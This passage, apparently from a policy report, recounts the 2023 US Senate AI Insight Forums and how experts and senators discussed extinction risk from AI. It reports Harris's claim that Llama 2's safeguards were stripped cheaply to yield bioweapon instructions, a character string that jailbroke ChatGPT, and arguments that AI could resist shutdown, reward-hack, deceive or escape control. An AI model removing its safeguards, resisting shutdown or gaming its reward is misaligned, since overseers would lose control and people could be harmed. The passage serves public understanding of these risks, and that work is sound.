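Each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice. The technology executives included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Arvind Krishna of IBM. Bill Gates, a former head of Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also attended. CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, whose list was compiled from news accounts, also includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Chowdhury and Delangue, who had testified to the House Science Committee in June. Labour and civil rights leaders were there too, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership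 Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

Miller calculated that about 60 per cent of the guests were public figures from prominent technology companies. The day before, Lazzaro (2023) had complained in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I.* that the government was "limiting who's in the conversation". Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who took part in the fourth forum, said she was unhappy that the first "wasn't balanced", since it was perhaps the most visible. She was glad that later forums had more diverse guests.

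Schumer defended the guest list in his prepared opening, published as *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. He called the guests "a very balanced group" and said that Congress needed sceptics from both inside and outside the industry, including labour and civil rights leaders. His description overstated the balance of the first forum but was more accurate for the series. Of the 108 people who took part in the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia.

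The guest list also determined who could speak about extinction. On 13 September, senators heard about existential risk largely from businessmen. Bengio and Russell, who had explained the danger to the Judiciary subcommittee in July, did not attend a forum until December.

### What the published remarks show

In his prepared opening, Schumer spoke of "very real risks" and of the rogue actors, unscrupulous companies and foreign adversaries who might cause harm, but he did not mention extinction or doomsday. The week before, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, he had asked for new ways to protect children and privacy and to "prevent racial bias, prevent doomsday scenarios".

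After the forum, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer used the phrase "doomsday scenarios" twice more, both times referring to what guests had said. He told reporters that safeguards had to deal with bias, lost jobs and "even the kinds of doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room". He did not name the guests or describe their scenarios, and "doomsday" could mean extinction, a pandemic or a nuclear war started by mistake. He had by then used the word at a think tank in June, in his list of topics, on the Senate floor, where he credited no expert, and to reporters. He was evidently willing to raise the subject in public, at least briefly and as one item in a list.

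Schumer also said that he had asked the guests whether AI needed government regulation, and that every one of them raised a hand. The Press Herald carried a report of the same vote. Schumer took the result as a message that Congress had to try to act.

But he had asked very little of them. Guests could raise a hand whether they feared extinction, feared fake campaign videos, or ran a company and expected to help write the rules. Krishna, for example, opposed the licensing that some other companies wanted, according to a person who attended. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, told Fox Business that the guests' agreement made him hopeful, but that they had not discussed in detail how to regulate (*Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*). The vote showed that nobody in the room would openly defend having no regulation, but not that the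 guests took the threat of extinction seriously. Schumer first asked guests in December how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### Musk's warning

The evidence for Musk's warning comes from people who were in the room. The person who described Krishna's position, who spoke anonymously, citing the forum's rules, told the Associated Press that Musk and Schmidt had raised existential risks from AI. Kang similarly reported that Musk "warned of civilizational risks", while Pichai talked about health and energy and Zuckerberg about openness.

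These accounts are credible because they agree with each other, with the pause letter Musk had signed in March, and with Schumer's public remark about doomsday scenarios. But they don't establish how likely Musk thought a disaster was or what he wanted senators to do about it. A risk to civilisation could mean the death of everyone or the collapse of governments.

Musk's warning was also a small part of the event. Attendees told reporters that the meeting was primarily about future regulation (Fortune, 2023). Jalonick and O'Brien described warnings by Musk and Altman about losing control of AI as "evoking popular science fiction" and wrote that many lawmakers worried more about jobs and misinformation. The reporters were not mocking anyone, but a senator who repeated Musk's warning outside the forum could expect the press to make the same comparison.

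### Harris, Zuckerberg and Llama 2

Harris and Zuckerberg had the sharpest reported exchange of the day. It was about Llama 2, a language model that Meta let anyone download and modify. Companies such as OpenAI keep their best models on their own computers, where they can monitor users and change the safeguards. A developer can't do either once people have downloaded its model.

According to the Press Herald, Harris said that his team had removed Meta's safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given them instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet.

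The accounts differ on the rest. In one, Zuckerberg said a guide was available on YouTube, Harris disputed this, and the forum went straight on to the next speaker. In that account, a senator recalled the exchange as one of the few moments that had caught people's attention. In another, which Benzinga took from Politico, Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search and the audience burst out laughing.

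The published material settles only a little of this. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), the web page for a podcast episode, confirms that Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin attended and criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, agreed that Congress should "support innovation and safeguards". But he had prepared those remarks in advance, so they cannot show how he answered Harris.

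Benzinga went too far in writing that Zuckerberg had "debunked" the claim. He had a reasonable point about Llama 2. If Amodei's July testimony about the limits of existing models was right, instructions from Llama 2 probably added little to what a determined person could find. But Harris had also said that a few hours' work could remove the safeguards, and being able to find the instructions through a search does not rebut that. The same weakness would matter much more in a stronger model, and Meta could not recall one after release, as Matheny had warned the House Science Committee in June.

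If the story about the laughter is true, it complicates the idea that experts make a warning safe to repeat. The transcripts of the May and July hearings record no laughter after a mention of danger. At the forum, people reportedly laughed at an invited guest describing his own test of a model. They may have been laughing at Zuckerberg's quick reply rather than at the thought of a biological weapon. Either way, a senator who had planned to quote Harris the next day would have had good reason to quote someone else.

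### 24 October: Tegmark and the investors

The second forum, on innovation, lasted three hours and had 21 guests. Fewer senators came than in September. Warren, who had objected to the format, was among the senators a reporter saw going in.

One guest was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. Another was Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had published a manifesto in praise of technology a week earlier. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported his argument that, because AI might save lives, any pause that allowed preventable deaths was "a form of murder". That passage was about a pause, though Miller wrote that Andreessen appeared to equate regulation with murder.

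Like many people who warn about AI, Andreessen weighs a large number of possible deaths against the harm of being wrong. His argument holds only if AI saves more lives than it endangers, which he and Tegmark disagreed about. It is also much weaker against a six-month delay than against a permanent ban.

The hosts published the guests' written contributions in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark (2023) discussed extinction at length in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*. He quoted the extinction statement and a January 2023 interview in which Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He also warned in his own words that dangerous and unpredictable systems could "even wipe out humanity".

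He tried to show that this did not put him on the side opposed to innovation. He divided AI into three kinds:

- **Narrow AI**, which developers design for a specific task.
- **Controllable general-purpose AI**, which can do many tasks about as well as the brightest people, and some of them better.
- **Uncontrollable AI**, often called superintelligence, which far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

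Tegmark argued that the first two kinds could provide nearly all the benefits that people hoped for, so the country could do without the third. He said that experts agreed, but he did not name them. His categories assume part of his conclusion, because he wrote that superintelligence "by definition" cannot be understood or effectively controlled, while other researchers hope to find ways of controlling it. His practical proposal depends less on this definition. To get a licence, a developer would have to prove that a highly capable system was suitable before deploying it. He wanted the government to refuse licences for uncontrollable AI until officials were certain they had adequate protocols.

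He also offered senators a commercial reason for caution, much as Matheny had in June. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Engineers at the company that made the faulty part had already identified the problem but had not told customers. Tegmark said the United States then authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years, and that an AI disaster could do similar damage to the AI industry. A senator who cared only about American technology could accept this argument without believing that AI might kill everyone.

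*Written Statement by John Doerr* (Doerr, 2023) describes AI as the fourth "tech tsunami" since 1980. Doerr, who chaired the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, named factuality, bias, privacy and disinformation as challenges but did not mention a catastrophe. Most of his statement was about detecting cancer and strokes, tutoring students, competing with China and spending more on research. He wanted "prudent safeguards" but warned against laws that would stifle innovation. The dangers he described would not justify the licences Tegmark proposed.

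Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, wrote of "dangerous pitfalls" in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Nelson, 2023), but she began with the number of jobs that AI might replace. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable.

The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer told the Senate that just about everyone had agreed that $32 billion in federal spending was "really a floor, not a ceiling". Doerr had asked for the same sum. It came from a government commission's 2021 report, and Schumer had already heard it in September. Schumer then spoke about speed, China and innovation. He listed the harms to minimise as job loss, racial and gender bias, and economic displacement. He warned that the whole AI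 enterprise "could go off the rails", but he did not mention extinction or the doomsday scenarios he had raised in September.

Schumer's summary kept to innovation, the topic of the October forum, so senators who had missed the meeting heard the investors' figure but none of Tegmark's warning. Embarrassment is an unlikely reason for the omission, since Schumer had already used the word "doomsday" in public and promised a forum on the subject. On the day of the October forum, Tegmark had complained that Congress was moving too slowly on existential risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

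### The November forums

Catastrophic risk does not seem to have been a subject of the five forums in November. According to Miller, they dealt with work, high-impact uses such as banking and medicine, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The closest reference to it in Miller's account is a remark by Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, who said after the sixth forum that people had used "fear about future risks" to attack openly released models.

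## 6 December 2023: the forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Schumer devoted the eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", to catastrophic risk. It began at 10:30 a.m. on 6 December, and the ninth forum, on national security, began at 3 p.m. Schumer announced both on the Senate floor that day, in a short speech that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*.

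Seventeen guests came, including Bengio and Russell, who had testified in July. Miller reported that the room was more crowded than usual, but mostly with guests and staff. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended at least part of the session, Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. More than 65 senators had come to the first forum in September, but at most six came to this one, the only forum devoted to doomsday scenarios.

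The hosts published written statements by 15 of the guests in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and several guests talked to reporters after the forum.

### Schumer's opening

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, divided the morning into an hour on long-term risks, which he and Young would lead, and an hour on solutions, led by Rounds and Heinrich. To introduce the danger, he said everyone remembered the letter in which scientists, experts and technology leaders had expressed their fear that "we do not adequately understand the potential risk of advanced AI". This was the pause letter, and Schumer, like Hawley and Rounds before him, overstated its scope by describing it as a call for a pause on "AI development". He did not mention the extinction statement, which would have suited the session better.

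He then mostly asked questions. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans, and how many breakthroughs stood between existing models and an AI so capable that people would see it as a "digital god". He also asked whether other countries would slow the development of AGI if the United States did. He wanted the guests to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic.

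Schumer also asked for new metaphors. He was tired of hearing AI compared to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons, and called the comparisons clumsy. In statements his guests had already submitted, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who ran the investment firm AI Fund, compared AI to electricity, and Bengio compared advanced models to uranium.

### Asking everyone for a p(doom)

According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, people in the room said Schumer began by asking every participant for a p(doom), here meaning the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up. Miller reported that Schumer also asked for a "p(hope)" and gave each guest thirty seconds or less.

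A p(doom) expresses how strongly someone believes that a disaster will happen. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but nobody had built an AGI, so the guests had no comparable record to use. The answer also depends on what counts as doom. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes two 2023 estimates by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, either of which could be called his p(doom). He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow have "irreversibly messed up our future" in that time.

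Schumer asked for such a number from both people who feared extinction and people who thought the fear absurd, and he could not control their answers. A senator who quotes Hinton, by contrast, has chosen the expert and knows what the quotation says. Schumer also made no claim of his own and did not need an expert's authority to ask the question. At the hearings in May and July, no senator had asked a witness how likely extinction was.

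Participants told reporters it was "surreal" and "mind boggling" to hear the term in a Senate forum. One said the answers were "all over the place" and that some people declined to give any. Only a few are public:

| Participant | Answer |
|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Somewhere in double digits, as a percentage |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Rejected the question |
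| Hodan Omaar, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | About the same as for other hypothetical, unproven risks |
| "A number of people", according to Russell | Zero |

Bourgon told Miller that he saw little use in finding an exact number. He considered the odds unacceptable whether they were those of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) or Russian roulette (about 17 per cent).

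Russell objected that the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem". Governments and companies can decide whether to build a dangerous machine, whereas a weather forecaster cannot change the weather. That is a sensible objection to expressing the risk as a single number, although it is still possible to estimate what will happen if nobody changes course. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) made such a judgement when it called moving further towards AGI with current levels of safety "an unacceptable risk".

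He also told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Outsiders cannot check this without the full list of answers. Ng and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, both invested in AI and dismissed the danger in writing. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI also had money at stake, and they wrote at length about catastrophic risks. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, Ng in turn accused nonprofits of inventing "phantoms" to raise money to fight them.

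Schumer declined to give Axios his own p(doom). He may have feared ridicule, felt unqualified, or seen no advantage in giving reporters a number for a headline. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher may use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but most people hear it as they would hear the odds of a plane crash. If Schumer, as Senate majority leader, had said "ten per cent" in 2023, he would probably have alarmed many people, whatever he meant by it.

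Young answered the forum's question later, when Casado turned it back on him at a conference, according to a transcript published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Young put the chance at "low, but not non-existent". He thought AI might make the world less stable in the short run but reduce the overall risk of catastrophe in the long run. He wanted to hedge against doomsday scenarios, starting with more study, before taking costlier action. Few people at the investor's event would have welcomed a high number, but Young still said publicly, speaking for himself, that the danger was serious enough to justify precautions.

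### How people might lose control

In July Bengio had explained why a capable system with a badly specified goal might resist being switched off. In December he described three ways a system might acquire a bad goal.

Somebody might give it one on purpose. A few AI researchers had said publicly that they would like machines to replace humanity, and Bengio wanted to make acting on that wish a crime. A well-meaning developer might also fail to build in limits that hold. Researchers had found a string of characters that, when added to a request, made ChatGPT answer questions it would normally refuse.

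The last possibility comes from training by reward, in which developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to earn higher scores. They hope it will learn to behave well, but they cannot check exactly what goal it has learned. It may instead learn to pursue high scores for their own sake, and could then take control from its operators and reward itself, which researchers call reward hacking. Bengio cited theoretical results showing that this happens when such a system is capable enough.

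He also described a slower loss of control that could happen without AI turning against people. Companies and armies might hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than people, and because their rivals are doing the same. Human oversight would shrink because checking the AI's work takes time and money.

Russell repeated much of his July testimony and this time cited the extinction statement in support. In a footnote, he said thousands of media articles had repeated the mistake of films such as *Terminator*, in which the trouble starts when a machine becomes conscious. "In fact, competence is the problem," he wrote, comparing it to losing at chess to a stronger program. At the House hearing in June, Chowdhury had called "Terminator type narratives" very far away, but Russell's argument does not rely on them.

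Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000 that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He made the strongest claim, arguing in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that AI would not stop at human level. He reasoned that once engineers automate a task such as chess, machines soon surpass people at it permanently. He expected the same of science, persuasion and "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world".

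People would then have to live alongside something more capable than themselves. Bourgon pointed out that humans had driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. To avoid the same fate, developers would have to give an AI the same goals as people, which would at least require understanding how it works. But developers "grow" a modern AI system by training it rather than designing it piece by piece, and when they look inside they find trillions of numbers. If someone built smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem, Bourgon wrote, "the most likely outcome" was human extinction.

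He said existing systems posed no such threat. His conclusion also depends on the claim, which he asserted more than he proved, that a system nobody fully understands will probably have goals that conflict with human survival. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, was much less certain. He thought building safe systems as intelligent as their designers might be "tricky", but might also turn out to be easy.

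### Ng's one in ten million

Ng had spoken to many of the people who feared extinction, but wrote, "I just don't get it". He thought most of their arguments came down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He said he could not prove that AI would not kill everyone, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not attract murderous aliens.

He also objected to using expert opinion as evidence. People tend to overestimate the probability of very unlikely disasters, and he saw no reason to exempt AI scientists. He wanted something better than "appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions". Bengio had proposed much the same averaging in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on his website, where he suggested taking the unknown probabilities from a poll of experts in several fields, preferably after they had read the arguments.

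Ng's alternative was to list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate each and multiply them. He worked through one example, covering the next hundred years:

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone, such as control of nuclear weapons | Less than 1 in 100 |
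| All three | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 |

He calculated that, at that rate, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before AI destroyed it. He presented the calculation as an illustration of the method and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable.

The method is useful because it shows exactly where people disagree. Bourgon might have accepted some of Ng's reasoning about weapons, but he could not have accepted the first line, because he believed that without a breakthrough in alignment, a smarter-than-human system would probably come into conflict with people. Ng based his 1 in 1,000 mainly on the observation that existing AI already knows it should obey the law and avoid harm.

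Ng described his own test of this observation in a letter to readers the following week, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He gave GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and said that humans were the biggest cause of them. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the function, and it suggested measures such as a publicity campaign instead. This is reassuring about GPT-4, but Bourgon had already conceded that existing systems were not the danger.

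The multiplication is also valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI clever enough to hide its purpose from every other system is also more likely to be able to get weapons. If Ng's first figure were kept but the other two steps each had a probability of 1 in 2, the result would be 1 in 4,000, which is 2,500 times his.

After the forum, Russell gave a more general reply to Miller, saying that people were entitled to be sceptical about the risk if they already knew how to control such a machine, but "nobody was putting their hand up". Bengio wanted regulators to treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer showed otherwise, as they do with a new drug. Ng did not think sceptics should have to prove a negative, but Bengio was asking companies for something much more reasonable, which was scientific evidence that a particular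 product was safe enough. Nobody knew how to provide that evidence for a machine more capable than its testers, however.

### Black holes and a "God-like" machine

The day before the forum, Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported a common complaint that talk of doomsday distracted people from nearer risks or served to frighten them into protecting big companies. Omaar, a senior policy analyst, shared some of that suspicion. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in a widely read newspaper article. She thought such religious language polarised the debate and made disaster seem to follow naturally from scientists' pride. Schumer had just used similar language in his opening, when he spoke of a "digital god".

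Omaar compared the fear of AGI with fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people had worried that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had discussed the possibility in print and newspapers had exaggerated it, but nothing happened. She thought stopping the research would have been a mistake.

The comparison shows that a frightening scenario backed by scientists can be wrong. But its weak point is that some of the people warning about AI were also building it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, and Bengio wrote in his own statement that "even leading AI developers admit that it has the potential for extreme harm".

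Omaar did not conclude that senators should ignore the danger, because some experts warned of it, others dismissed it, and policymakers could not know who was right. She proposed an institute modelled on SETI, the search for signals from alien civilisations. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, and alert the world if anyone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it.

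This would be cheap and would not require anyone to believe that AGI was close. It would help very little if Bourgon was right, because he expected people to lose control soon after such a system became possible, and a warning that came once AGI existed might leave no time to respond. Bourgon wanted governments to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that they could do so safely.

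### Tests and what they can measure

Kaplan and Mądry both argued for evidence. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) wanted to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions". His Preparedness team at OpenAI was developing tests for personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and a model's ability to act on its own. It would also look for dangers nobody had yet thought of. OpenAI would set thresholds that triggered changes in how it secured, developed and released its models.

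Kaplan described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had published in September. It assigned models to safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models required stricter precautions, and if Anthropic could not provide them in time, it would have to pause training more powerful models. This was a conditional version of the proposal in the pause letter, but Anthropic would decide when the condition was met.

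Kaplan also added to Amodei's case for building a technology that worried them both. He argued that many serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers needed such systems to study them. He acknowledged that safety research might also speed up the technology it was meant to make safe, and called this a "balancing act".

Bourgon named Anthropic's policy as an example of companies reducing risks voluntarily. He did not think this would be enough, because investors had made AI companies so valuable that the companies had an almost irresistible reason to continue even if their models became dangerous. He wanted Congress to require tests and to let the government's new AI Safety Institute stop development in an emergency. For the longer term, he wanted a register of advanced chips, a licensing office, and an international coalition whose members would agree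 not to build smarter-than-human AI. The coalition would confine the necessary hardware to a limited number of monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

A test also needs something to compare its results with, as Titus (2023) argued about biological weapons in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*. Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California, had asked several teams that tested AI models how much of the dangerous information was already on the internet. As far as he knew, nobody had compared the test results with what was online.

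Another guest, Rocco Casagrande, chaired Gryphon Scientific, a firm that Anthropic had hired to test whether its models could help people misuse biology. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) describes an early trial in which RAND, working with his team, asked groups of researchers to plan a hypothetical attack, some with an advanced AI model and others with only the internet. The groups with AI did significantly better at the operational side of planning but not at the science, though there were too few groups for a firm conclusion. In separate tests, Casagrande's team found that earlier versions of the models had answered its questions much worse than newer ones, and he feared that the next generation would close the remaining gap.

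Ng thought the danger was smaller. He wrote that ChatGPT could tell people to find a good coach and train hard, but winning an Olympic medal would still be difficult. In his later letter he argued that if a tool speeds up a step that makes up a tenth of a job, at least nine tenths of the work remains. Casagrande in effect answered that the models gave useful information at every stage his team had asked about. But he agreed that nobody had run an experiment large enough to show how much this would help an attacker in practice. Titus added that excessive caution had its own doomsday scenario, in which restrictions on AI delay new medicines and people die as a result.

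This part of the debate was easier to settle than the argument about extinction, because researchers could run a bigger trial. No trial could show directly whether a machine that did not yet exist would act against its developers. The closest equivalent was an experiment described in Kaplan's statement, in which Anthropic planned to deliberately train small, weak models to be deceptive and then measure how the tendency changed as models grew.

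### Open models

In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) put "AI Doomerism" at the top of his list of threats. He complained that people predicted the end of humanity with "minimal or no data", and feared that their warnings would lead to laws against releasing models openly. He argued that openness makes software safer because thousands of people can look for flaws in it, and that licences would protect large companies from competition.

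Casado offered no data of his own for these claims, and one was wrong. People worried about safety often pointed out that AI models are "black boxes", whose reasoning nobody can follow, and Casado wrote that recent advances had "now solved this problem". Kaplan, whose company was working on it, told the same forum that it was "a very difficult problem", though he was optimistic that researchers could make progress.

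Russell took the opposite view on openness. He argued, much as Harris had in September, that people can easily strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. He wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. He did not explain what would stop people from removing this code along with the safeguards.

Bengio partly shared Casado's fear of a few powerful companies. He worried that one closed AI far ahead of all others could give its owner too much power, or leave everyone defenceless if it escaped control. But he thought publishing the most capable models was worse, because nobody would know where the copies were. He wanted a regulator to decide which powerful models companies could release, and several democracies to fund nonprofit laboratories that would develop and share defences.

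The two sides also disagreed about which systems to regulate. Bengio proposed starting with models that take an exceptional amount of computing power to train, since regulators cannot know what a model will do before somebody has built it. This would spare most small companies and universities, which answers part of the complaint about protecting large firms. Ng compared this approach to regulating electric motors by horsepower, even though a small motor can power machinery in a weapons laboratory and a large one can drive a family car. He would regulate the laboratory and the car instead. He would also set stricter requirements for products with many users. That works well for disinformation, but it could miss a terrorist with a single copy of a model, or a system that escapes control without having any customers.

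Casado and Russell disagreed on the question about other countries that Schumer had raised in his opening, and neither could prove the other wrong. Casado warned that restraint would hand America's lead to China. Russell thought that countries could agree on limits, as they had for the gases that damage the ozone layer, because every state wanted to keep AI "entirely under human control".

### The case for starting with present harms

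Janet Haven ran Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she did not deny that a doomsday scenario was possible, but she thought Congress should begin with people whom AI was already harming, such as patients who received worse treatment because of racial bias and people who lost benefits through arbitrary decisions. Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, was also a guest.

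Haven called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable", meaning that no evidence could count against them. Earlier politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what nuclear weapons did to people and cities, but she saw no comparable evidence for AI.

Bengio agreed that society should usually deal with a technology's risks as they appear, but he made an exception for AI because the first serious failure might be too big to recover from. Haven cited Hiroshima as evidence, but waiting for an equivalent is a poor plan if the disaster is a permanent loss of control. Her argument is stronger as a warning about priorities, since Congress has limited time and cannot test every forecast.

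She also described the scenario she doubted as "a sentient superintelligence" and treated this as another name for AGI. Russell addressed that idea in his footnote about films, and his definition of AGI does not include sentience.

Haven's proposals were compatible with much of what the more worried guests wanted. She argued that laws requiring rigorous tests, reports and openness about training data would help people now and also reveal new dangers later. She said tests on AI and biological weapons already showed this working. She also wanted Congress to preserve the option of not using a system if it proved unsafe, which she called an "irreplaceable policy lever" for those who feared an existential threat.

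Haven's criticism of alignment was harder to reconcile with their views. A system can do what its developer wants and still harm people, if the developer wants the wrong thing. She wanted the public to have a say in what AI was for. Bengio also worried about who would control a superhuman machine that followed instructions, but he did not think anyone yet knew how to build one.

Okezue Bell, who led the group Fidutam, told Miller that one of the most contentious questions was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. He said discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into existential risks. Several guests thought dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones.

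### What Schumer said they all agreed on

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which "we can all agree". He said AI had great promise but also posed immediate and long-term risks. Competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, if leading companies took a more open approach. The country needed guardrails against unscrupulous companies. Research on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems", so the federal government should help it happen quickly.

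Schumer made the last point, that AI poses an existential risk, in his own voice. He presented the whole list as common ground but did not credit any expert with that idea. This went further than his opening, where he cited a letter by other people and asked a series of questions about the danger.

The written statements do not support Schumer's claim of agreement. Bengio and Russell had argued that openly released models increased the danger, so the second point was much closer to Casado's position than to theirs. Ng saw no plausible path to extinction, so he would have had little reason to call any research the key to preventing it. Schumer's list also left out the most demanding proposals, including licences, a duty on developers to prove safety, and Bourgon's international coalition, so a senator could accept all four points and vote only for more research money.

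Schumer also told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophic risks than he had expected, according to Axios. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* similarly reported that he found the panel calmer than the many experts who had spoken about risks to civilisation.

He did not say whom he meant. The description best fits Kaplan and Mądry. Their chief executives had signed the extinction statement, but neither Kaplan nor Mądry used the word "extinction", and Kaplan wrote twice that existing systems were not an "imminent concern". It does not fit Bourgon, who called extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI too soon, Russell, who listed it among the risks of AGI, or Bengio, who wrote that catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". These three may have sounded calmer in person, and hearing several people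 answer "zero" in thirty seconds each would also have made the discussion calmer. But Schumer's remark could easily have led readers to think that the experts had changed their minds, even though those who had warned senators in July had repeated their warnings in writing.

Other attendees told the Washington Examiner that the panel had been clearly divided. Young said it would be easy to sort every risk into "doomsday level" or "not doomsday level", but there were many gradations in between, and he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. This let him take the subject seriously without choosing between Bourgon and Ng.

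Rounds told Axios that the hosts had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them because committees would be more willing to work on ideas they could treat as their own. He was not worried that the European Union was about to finish its AI law first, since he expected strict rules there to drive developers to the United States. Schumer said Congress could not legislate in every area but that work had begun. None of them named a measure against losing control of AI. The four hosts, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, listed "potential doomsday scenarios" in their 2024 roadmap among the risks that had brought them together.

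### The afternoon forum on national security

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* described the afternoon's subject as including "maximizing AI development to bolster America's military capabilities". Most of the 21 guests came from technology, defence or national security. Miller counted eight references to China, its government or its investors in Schumer's roughly 450-word opening remarks.

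The guests discussed military budgets, security clearances and the use of AI in Ukraine. Matthew Biggs, the leader of an engineers' union, came closest to the morning's subject when he insisted that humans take part in every decision about national security. Representatives of civil liberties groups objected that the government exempted its security agencies from many of its own safeguards. Miller's list of the issues discussed does not include AGI or loss of control, although the morning's guests had warned that AI might get into weapons systems. Schumer said as he left that there was agreement on the need for more investment in AI for defence.

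## Bills and frameworks that members drew from the testimony

Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework in the week before the first forum, and three more proposals followed over the next two years. By mid-September 2026, none of them had become law.

| Text | Sponsors | Gravest danger named | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for a U.S. AI Act, September 2023 | Blumenthal, Hawley | Abuses such as deepfakes and election interference | Remained an outline |
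| Framework on extreme AI risks, April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Became a bill in December 2024, which lapsed |
| Senate working group's roadmap, May 2024 | Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds, Young | "Potential doomsday scenarios" | Went to committees as advice |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | "Existential threats to humanity" | Still awaiting a vote in September 2026 |

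### A licence without the warning

The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal published the 2023 framework as a short outline with five headings. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, handling data and reporting harmful incidents. Injured people could sue, and AI companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

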